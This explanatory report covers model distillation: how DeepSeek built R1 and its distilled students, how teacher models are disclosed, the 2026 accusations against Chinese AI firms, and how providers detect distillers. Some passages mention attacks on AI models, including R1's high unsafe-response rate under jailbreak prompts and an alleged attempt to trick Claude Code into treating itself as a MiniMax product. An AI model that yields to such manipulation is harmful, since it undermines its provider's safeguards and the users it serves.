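DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The researchers began by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model, and named the result R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the final answers. Each attempt then got a score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

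Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example ignores.) If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

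No teacher wrote any of the reasoning in this stage. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US maths competition for strong secondary-school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in several stages, using text from its own models. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions, DeepSeek-V3 tidied up the correct answers, and people checked the results. The researchers trained V3-Base on these answers and then applied reinforcement learning again to produce an intermediate model, which generated most of the 800,000 examples.

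DeepSeek collected the reasoning examples by rejection sampling, in which a model answers each question several times and the developer keeps only the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged some of the answers that a simple program couldn't check. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or ran to very long paragraphs. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had already used to train V3.

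The paper's supplement gives the exact total as 804,745 examples, including 395,285 on maths and 211,129 on code. The average example is 5,355 tokens long, so the set contains about 4.3 billion tokens.

DeepSeek used these examples to train R1, which then went through a final round of reinforcement learning. It also used them to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models. DeepSeek's model page lists them as four of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion.

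DeepSeek's researchers describe the examples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", which is slightly imprecise. An unfinished version of R1 wrote the reasoning, and V3 helped produce much of the rest. The imprecision hardly matters when one company owns every model involved, but it would matter a lot if one of them belonged to someone else.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The six students learned only by imitating text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. To test whether a small model could do as well through reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model this way for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science questions. DeepSeek then compared this model with the R1 student built on the same base. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt, with R1 included for comparison.

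| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On every test, the distilled model scored higher than the model trained without a teacher. On AIME, distillation closed 78% of the gap between that model and a teacher about 20 times its size. The difference on MATH-500 is small only because all three models score close to full marks.

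A possible reason is that, under the scoring rule above, a small model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, whereas a teacher's trace shows it how to reach the answer. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their longer answers tended to be repetitive.

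The comparison is too favourable to distillation because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Scientific American reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of roughly $6 million for its base model. DeepSeek had to pay for both before it could distil anything. An outsider who only pays to query the teacher avoids most of that expense, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic object to.

Distillation was also limited here, since the student scored below R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

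DeepSeek's researchers oversold one result. They wrote that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, outperformed "the best closed-source models". It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, which is remarkable for a model that can run on a phone. But it scored only 16.9% on programming, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9%. DeepSeek also reported that OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model, scored 79.2% on the same AIME problems.

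### Permission to distil R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence and announced that customers could use its API outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. According to a copy of the model's information page on AlphaNeural, a third-party site, the licence covers commercial use and "distillation for training other LLMs". A company could therefore collect a million answers from R1 through DeepSeek's API and sell a rival model trained on them. Doing the same with ChatGPT or Claude would break the terms described in the previous section.

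However, DeepSeek can only grant rights it has. The two Llama students remain subject to Meta's licence because they are built on Meta's models. If OpenAI had some claim over the answers that ended up in V3-Base's training data, DeepSeek's licence couldn't waive it.

Developers who distil R1 have little reason to hide it. But unlike Meta's Llama licence, R1's licence doesn't require them to name the teacher when they distribute the resulting model.

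### What DeepSeek disclosed about OpenAI's outputs

Soon after R1's release, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. US officials have since made their own allegations. In the first version of the R1 preprint, DeepSeek listed "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers" among the methods it had explored for collecting its first few thousand examples, but it didn't name the models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the passage.

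The *Nature* supplement is clearer on this, stating that R1-Zero wrote those examples and V3 edited them. But one sentence says only that "an LLM" rewrote further examples in a more conversational style. This was probably also V3, because the next paragraph describes V3 doing much the same task.

DeepSeek's researchers also wrote that the base model, V3-Base, learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, and that V3-Base might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They added that they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

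Taken literally, the first statement contradicts the second. They are consistent only if "synthetic data" means text that DeepSeek generated or added on purpose, and excludes model output it collected incidentally. Under the definition used here, a ChatGPT answer that somebody pasted into a forum is synthetic data however it reached the training set.

DeepSeek's researchers told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American. They again accepted that the base model would have been trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

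DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples is believable. OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of its o1 model, so DeepSeek had little to copy. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggest its recipe is good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication.

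DeepSeek also provided some experimental evidence by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. So reinforcement learning alone can substantially improve a model's reasoning. But the score was still far below R1's 79.8%, and Alibaba's training data could still have contained many ordinary ChatGPT answers.

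Those ordinary answers are the weak point in DeepSeek's account. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that already gets some attempts right. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the right answer is among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. V3-Base already made good guesses, and text from OpenAI's models may be part of the reason. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the model's ability to produce plausible solutions to the worked reasoning in its pre-training data.

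It is unclear how large a part OpenAI's text played, since "a significant number" of answers could mean ten thousand or ten million. Guo and colleagues published samples of their data and statistics about the rest, but DeepSeek did not publish the full training set. Without it, outsiders can't count the OpenAI answers, or remove the pages containing them and train a second base model to see how much worse it performs.

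*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, complains that even the 83-page supplement lacks key facts about where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it and whether it raised copyright problems. This goes a little too far, because the supplement does identify some sources, such as 5,151 programming problems from the website Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The criticism seems fair for the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3-Base.

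### Chinese papers that name American teachers

Other Chinese researchers have been more open about using American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Its findings, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describe researchers collecting answers and code from US models, companies writing software to automate the collection, and specialist workers preparing the material for training smaller Chinese models. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

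Reuters singled out three papers:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
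- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such teams.

None of the three organisations responded to Reuters. A former Alibaba engineer told the agency that distillation appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training as often as they like. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying too much on distillation, its own method, could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by stronger providers.

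These papers show that Chinese university and company researchers have openly used American models as teachers, but they are much weaker evidence about China's leading models. The 2024 project used about one example for every 75 in DeepSeek's set, and the other two trained small models. Public documents also contain only what people chose to disclose. Patents and job advertisements help a little, since companies write them for other reasons, but a firm that secretly collected millions of Claude's answers would be unlikely to mention it in any of these documents.

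### What authors have to disclose

Conferences ask about this, though not very forcefully. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its author checklist. In the 2025 checklist, it asks authors whether they credit the owners of any models and data they used, and whether they state and respect the licences and terms of use. It also asks them to describe any language model that forms an important part of their method. Both questions should apply to a paper that trains a student on GPT-4o's answers. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and referees have no practical way to check a "yes". The Association for Computational Linguistics has a similar checklist and also asks whether authors used other people's models and data as the owners intended.

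Journals tend to focus on whether readers can get the data. *Nature* requires papers to state this, and it accepted samples and statistics from Guo and colleagues. The referees got DeepSeek to add detail about the kinds of data it had used, though it did not release the full data.

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its uses, limits and training. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, and developers decide how much to include. Hugging Face's cards have standard fields for a model's licence, datasets and base model, but developers usually name the teacher in the body text, if at all. DeepSeek's card names R1 as the teacher of its six student models.

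The closest thing to a common standard is voluntary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, including what their five largest sources of synthetic data are and what they used the data for. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but all six companies whose changes Wan and colleagues list scored lower, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

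DeepSeek's results show a gap in the index. DeepSeek earned the points for both the sources and the purpose of its synthetic data because it named its own models. It got no points for explaining how it acquired its data overall, or for details of its web crawling. The OpenAI answers reached V3-Base through web pages, so the synthetic data questions don't cover them. Those questions also don't cover whether a teacher's owner agreed to the training.

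### Why an author might leave the teacher out

If a paper names GPT-4o as the teacher, OpenAI would only have to show that the student competes with its own models to have a contract claim. Alibaba sells models that compete with OpenAI's, so its researchers took a bigger risk by naming it than a university team would. Alibaba may not have broken the terms, since it might have had permission, or the particular models might not count as competitors.

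The NeurIPS checklist is meant to encourage openness, but it makes the problem worse because the most open authors face the most awkward question. Authors who name GPT-4o have to say whether the project respected OpenAI's terms. They are less likely to face that question if they write that "a strong commercial model" generated the data, and the referees may not press for a name.

Vague descriptions of the teacher model make a paper's results harder for other researchers to reproduce and check. To repeat the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment, another team needs to know that the answers came from o1, and preferably which version. If the teacher was trained on the test questions, its answers could pass them on to the student and inflate the student's score. Other researchers can't check for this unless they know which model was the teacher.

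Safety checks also depend on the student model's name. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, 85.9% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. An external filter reduced R1's figure to 4.3%, but people who download the weights don't get the filter. A school considering the smaller Llama student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for a homework helper could see from the name that R1 was the teacher. Its technicians could then look up these results and test the student for the same weakness, though it may do better or worse than R1.

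The three papers that Reuters singled out all named OpenAI's models, so fear of a breach does not stop every author from disclosing a teacher. But a search like this one would miss authors who did not name the models they used. Authors may also become more cautious now that a news agency has searched Chinese papers for evidence of distillation during a dispute between governments.

Conferences could make honest disclosure easier by requiring papers to name the teacher model and its version, while leaving questions about the terms of use to the author and the provider. Providers could help by promising not to act against academics who disclose what they did. They would have reason to hesitate, because the line between academic and commercial work is not always clear. The 2026 paper on teams of agents had authors from both a university and Meituan, so a promise that protected the university's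 researchers could also protect the company.

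## The 2026 accusations of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies

The owner of a teacher model can also disclose distillation by naming the companies it believes trained on its model's answers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. OpenAI and Google also complained of distillation that month, though Lawfare reports that Google's example involved only 100,000 queries to Gemini.

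The US government then made the same accusation, accusing Moonshot in July and naming six companies in September. The accusers have published a fair amount about who sent the questions, but much less about how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

### What Anthropic reported in February

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; rewording politically sensitive answers to satisfy censors | Request metadata, which Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
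| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 each, or 690 if the three companies' figures are added up instead. That is not many, since a coding agent can call a model dozens of times for one task and a busy programmer could pass 700 in a week. The number varied between accounts, however. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if it had 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each.

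A single account with 700 exchanges would not look suspicious, so Anthropic bases its case on coordination between accounts. It says DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and kept to the same timing. It also published an approximate example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic concedes that the prompt may seem benign on its own, but it treats tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, as evidence of distillation.

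Sending one prompt thousands of times can be innocent. A company that sells a data-analysis product built on Claude would do it every day, but it would have no obvious reason to spread the requests over hundreds of accounts under false names.

The evidence about MiniMax seems the strongest of the three because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the first day, so the match with MiniMax's product plans is probably stronger evidence.

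DeepSeek's share was small, at 150,000 exchanges. That is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train R1, and some were requests for Claude to grade answers rather than write them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

### Resellers and second-hand transcripts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Grey-market resellers get around this by opening accounts elsewhere and passing customers' requests through them. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations".

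Besides AI companies, the customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). The price is so low partly because some operators save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them to companies that train models.

Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with distillation traffic and unrelated requests mixed together. Proving that an account belongs to a reseller therefore doesn't prove that a particular AI company was behind it, or that anyone used it for distillation.

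A company might also train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself. Anthropic later reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts from data vendors. If SenseTime had done nothing else, it would have had no contract to break, much like someone who downloaded the Alpaca dataset. But Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude directly to write the software for its distillation work.

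### The accusation about Kimi K3

On 23 April, the White House also accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also accepted that the resulting models don't match all of the originals' capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

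In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the owner of the Qwen models. According to Uren, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account in six weeks. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

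Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 15 July. A week later Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built it by distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. He claimed that Moonshot had an internal platform for switching between ways of accessing American models, and that the company had trained on advanced Nvidia servers that it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew any of this.

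Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment. One of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable "went public on July 1", so the accusation would require Moonshot to have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post, along with complaints from AI experts that the officials had offered no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

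Xian's reply is only partly right. Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, but US export controls then cut off access, and customers regained it around 1 July. The window was therefore at most 36 days, minus the length of the suspension.

Moonshot also wouldn't have needed to train the whole model on Fable's answers. Developers can add a teacher's examples near the end of training, as DeepSeek did with the 800,000 it used for R1. Collecting that many would take a little over three days at 250,000 exchanges a day, the average in Anthropic's later figures for Moonshot.

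The dates allow for some Fable data late in K3's training, but they make it hard to believe that Fable accounts for most of what K3 can do. Moonshot would have had at most five weeks to collect the answers, filter them, train on them and test a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

A bigger problem for Kratsios is the detailed account of distillation campaigns against Claude that Anthropic (2026), the supposed victim, published on 10 September. According to Anthropic, Moonshot ran one of these campaigns, in which it extracted reasoning traces and secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of these requests, the vast majority to Opus, an older and less powerful line of models than Fable.

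The overview of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that only one of the report's cases involved Fable or a model of that class. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, went after Fable for its hacking skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results.

Anthropic's published evidence supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, but not the claim that it distilled Fable to make K3. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, and if it had caught Moonshot taking large amounts of data from Fable to build K3, it would surely have included that. The government may know something Anthropic doesn't, perhaps from an intelligence source inside China or from a cloud provider. Anthropic may also have held something back.

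### The advisory of 8 September

Two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the claim about K3. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also advise American providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers.

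MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The skills that DeepSeek allegedly distilled include "functional creation optimization", but it is unclear what this means.

The agencies think the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. US intelligence analysts conventionally use that word for a probability of about 55% to 80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. It adds that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

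In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot do list teacher models and skills without explaining how the agencies learned about them. But the teacher models can be checked against the relevant dates, and the DeepSeek list is inconsistent with them.

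The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Teacher on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Public release | Available before R1's release? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if it means GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear | Yes |
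| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Just about |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | Doubtful |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At least nine of the twelve teacher models were not on sale when DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 or V3 on their answers.

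The most charitable explanation is that the agencies also meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 through the rest of the year, so it could have trained the updated R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7, and the V3.2 model of December 2025 on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September, so either the "mid-2025" period or the list contains an error.

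This doesn't clear DeepSeek. It could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the original models, and the agencies may have good evidence about the later ones. But the agencies don't distinguish between the versions, so a reader can't tell which teachers they think contributed to the R1 released in January 2025. A list of mostly later models also doesn't rebut DeepSeek's denial that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples.

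The agencies show the same confusion when they call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek published the figure with the original V3, before most of the listed teacher models existed, and said at the time that it covered only the final training run and not earlier research.

The data would probably have cost little anyway. The R1 training set contained about 4.3 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for output from its Sonnet models, that much text would cost about $65,000. Distillation saves a large amount because somebody else has paid to develop the teacher, and even an accurate account of DeepSeek's own spending would not include that development cost.

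Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anybody may download that model and train another on its answers, so it doesn't belong on a list of malicious distillation. The list also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would be a poor teacher model in 2025. The agencies don't say how the list was compiled, but it might come from records of every American model that Moonshot's staff had used for any purpose.

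### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic's September figures are far larger than those from February. The daily averages below assume that the traffic was spread evenly over each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
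| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. In February the average account had fewer exchanges than that in total, so by the summer the volume from a single account had become suspicious as well.

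These numbers don't measure how much training data the companies got. Most of Zhipu's exchanges asked Claude to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek used part of their traffic to answer their own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of those answers. Alibaba also had Claude help with its internal software. Anthropic counts all of this as distillation attacks.

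To show that the traffic improved a Chinese model, an accuser has to establish that many accounts were working together, that a particular company controlled them, that the company trained on the answers, and that the training helped. Anthropic can observe the coordination between accounts directly because the requests ran on its systems. Outsiders can't repeat the observation, but Anthropic has little reason to invent 151 million requests, and the number is rather embarrassing for a company that bans Chinese customers.

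The claim that the accused companies controlled the accounts rests on inference. Anthropic claims "high confidence" and says that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. But metadata can be misleading, because an engineer at a Chinese company who secretly used Claude to write code at work might leave traces that point to the employer. This could explain a few hundred accounts, but it's a poor explanation for thousands sending the same kind of request.

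Training happens on the accused company's computers, where Anthropic normally can't see it. Yet Anthropic states as fact that Alibaba used the transcripts to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, without saying how it knows. The companies may have revealed their training work to Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop infrastructure for building models. If engineers pasted their training code into Claude, Anthropic could have read it. That code would be strong evidence, and publishing a redacted extract would convince many sceptics.

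No one has published evidence that training on Claude's answers made the models much better. An outsider would need to see the same model trained with and without those answers, and only the accused companies could run that comparison.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That conclusion does not follow, since a company can spend heavily on distilling American models and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

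US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. The Americans warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft. A US official said they made no concrete commitments.

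The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and none offered a measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes in its headline summary that the published disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

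Still, the numbers are big enough for the American view to be possible. If Alibaba kept just one in a hundred of its 151 million exchanges, it would have 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for R1. In DeepSeek's own experiments, training a small Qwen model on R1's examples improved it more than reinforcement learning alone did. Anthropic also reports significant gains from distillation in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures.

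Those experiments also support the opposite view, because the small student still scored below its teacher. A company that relied only on distillation would stay behind whichever model it copied. Moonshot says K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3's scores fit either view.

The phrase "main reason" also implies that the causes can be separated, which seems doubtful. A base model that can't follow a difficult proof won't learn much from Claude's proofs, and reinforcement learning may get further when it starts from a model that has seen good examples. If removing either the engineering or the distillation would erase most of a company's gain, either could fairly be called the main reason. The most defensible conclusion is that distillation probably saved these companies a good deal of time, though nobody has publicly measured how much.

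Beijing's replies haven't helped settle this. The Foreign Ministry called the advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry called it groundless and without legal basis. In July, China had answered the accusation about K3 by insisting that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

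These denials don't address the particulars. Neither ministry appears to have disputed a specific number or account. The Commerce Ministry's main argument is that distillation is a neutral technique everyone uses, but even if that is completely right, it doesn't rebut the accusations about false accounts. Apart from Xian's post and DeepSeek's answers about R1, the companies have mostly kept quiet, so the public record comes almost entirely from one side. Their silence isn't an admission, since any lawyer would recommend it to a company facing possible US sanctions.

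The Commerce Ministry also made a counter-accusation in July that many US companies had used Chinese models for distillation. Chen and Li repeat it without naming a company or a model. The accusation may well be true, but such distillation would often be allowed, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have released leading models under licences that permit it.

### Public naming by the company that was copied

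The best argument for other providers to name the companies they catch, as Anthropic did, is that those companies' users can then learn that their data may have been passed on. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude. The material from Xiaomi's users alone included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Someone who typed a confidential contract into Moonshot's Kimi would want to know that it may have ended up with an American company. If Anthropic had reported only "a Chinese laboratory", that person would not have known that the report might concern them.

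Naming the accused company also lets others check the accusation. Services that pass requests to several companies' models could search their own records for the weeks in question. The accused company can respond, and reporters can ask it to. China's Commerce Ministry did not name the American distillers it accused, so its accusation is impossible to test.

Outsiders can check much less than Anthropic suggested. In February it wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a summary. It shares technical indicators privately with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of the signs that exposed the accounts would help future distillers avoid detection. But the public then has to rely on a company's description of its competitors' misconduct.

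Anthropic has a lot to gain from that description. It competes with every company it named and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and so wasn't evidence that the export controls had failed. Its letter about Alibaba asked Washington for penalties and clearer antitrust rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). Alibaba's shares fell 4.8% in Hong Kong after the accusation, before anyone outside Anthropic had tested it.

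The accusations may still be true. People generally believe banks when they report being defrauded, but a bank's claim usually goes to the police or a court, where the other side can challenge it. Anthropic's claims have instead gone to senators, agencies and the press.

Naming the accused companies has not clearly deterred them. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and 12.1 million in just two weeks in July, about 80 times as many. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

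A stricter norm would keep the names and add some obligations. The accuser would say what it counts as an exchange, which of its models the accounts used, and, separately, how confident it is about control and about training. It would also let an independent reviewer inspect the logs in confidence and publish a verdict. A reviewer could quickly have noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight months after the model it had supposedly helped to train. Governments could follow the same norm, at least where doing so wouldn't expose a source.

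## Altered answers, hidden reasoning and identity checks

Public accusations haven't stopped distillation, so providers also try to prevent it on their own servers. They check who is opening an account, look for suspicious traffic, hide the model's reasoning, and sometimes change the answers so a model trained on them learns less.

Whether a customer is breaching the contract depends mostly on whether it is training a competing model, which a provider's computers can't detect. They record prompts, payment details and volumes, which could look much the same for a hospital sorting its letters and a rival training a chatbot.

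### Checking accounts and watching traffic

In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. Independent researchers use the same routes. Stricter checks probably burden a doctoral student or a two-person testing group more than a bank, because they have less paperwork to show.

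Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic. Besides the repetitive prompts and narrow focus already described, Anthropic treats content that would be valuable for training as a sign of distillation. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds other signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, or subscriptions with far more usage than one person could need. Limiting volume is worthwhile even if some distillers get through because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can collect.

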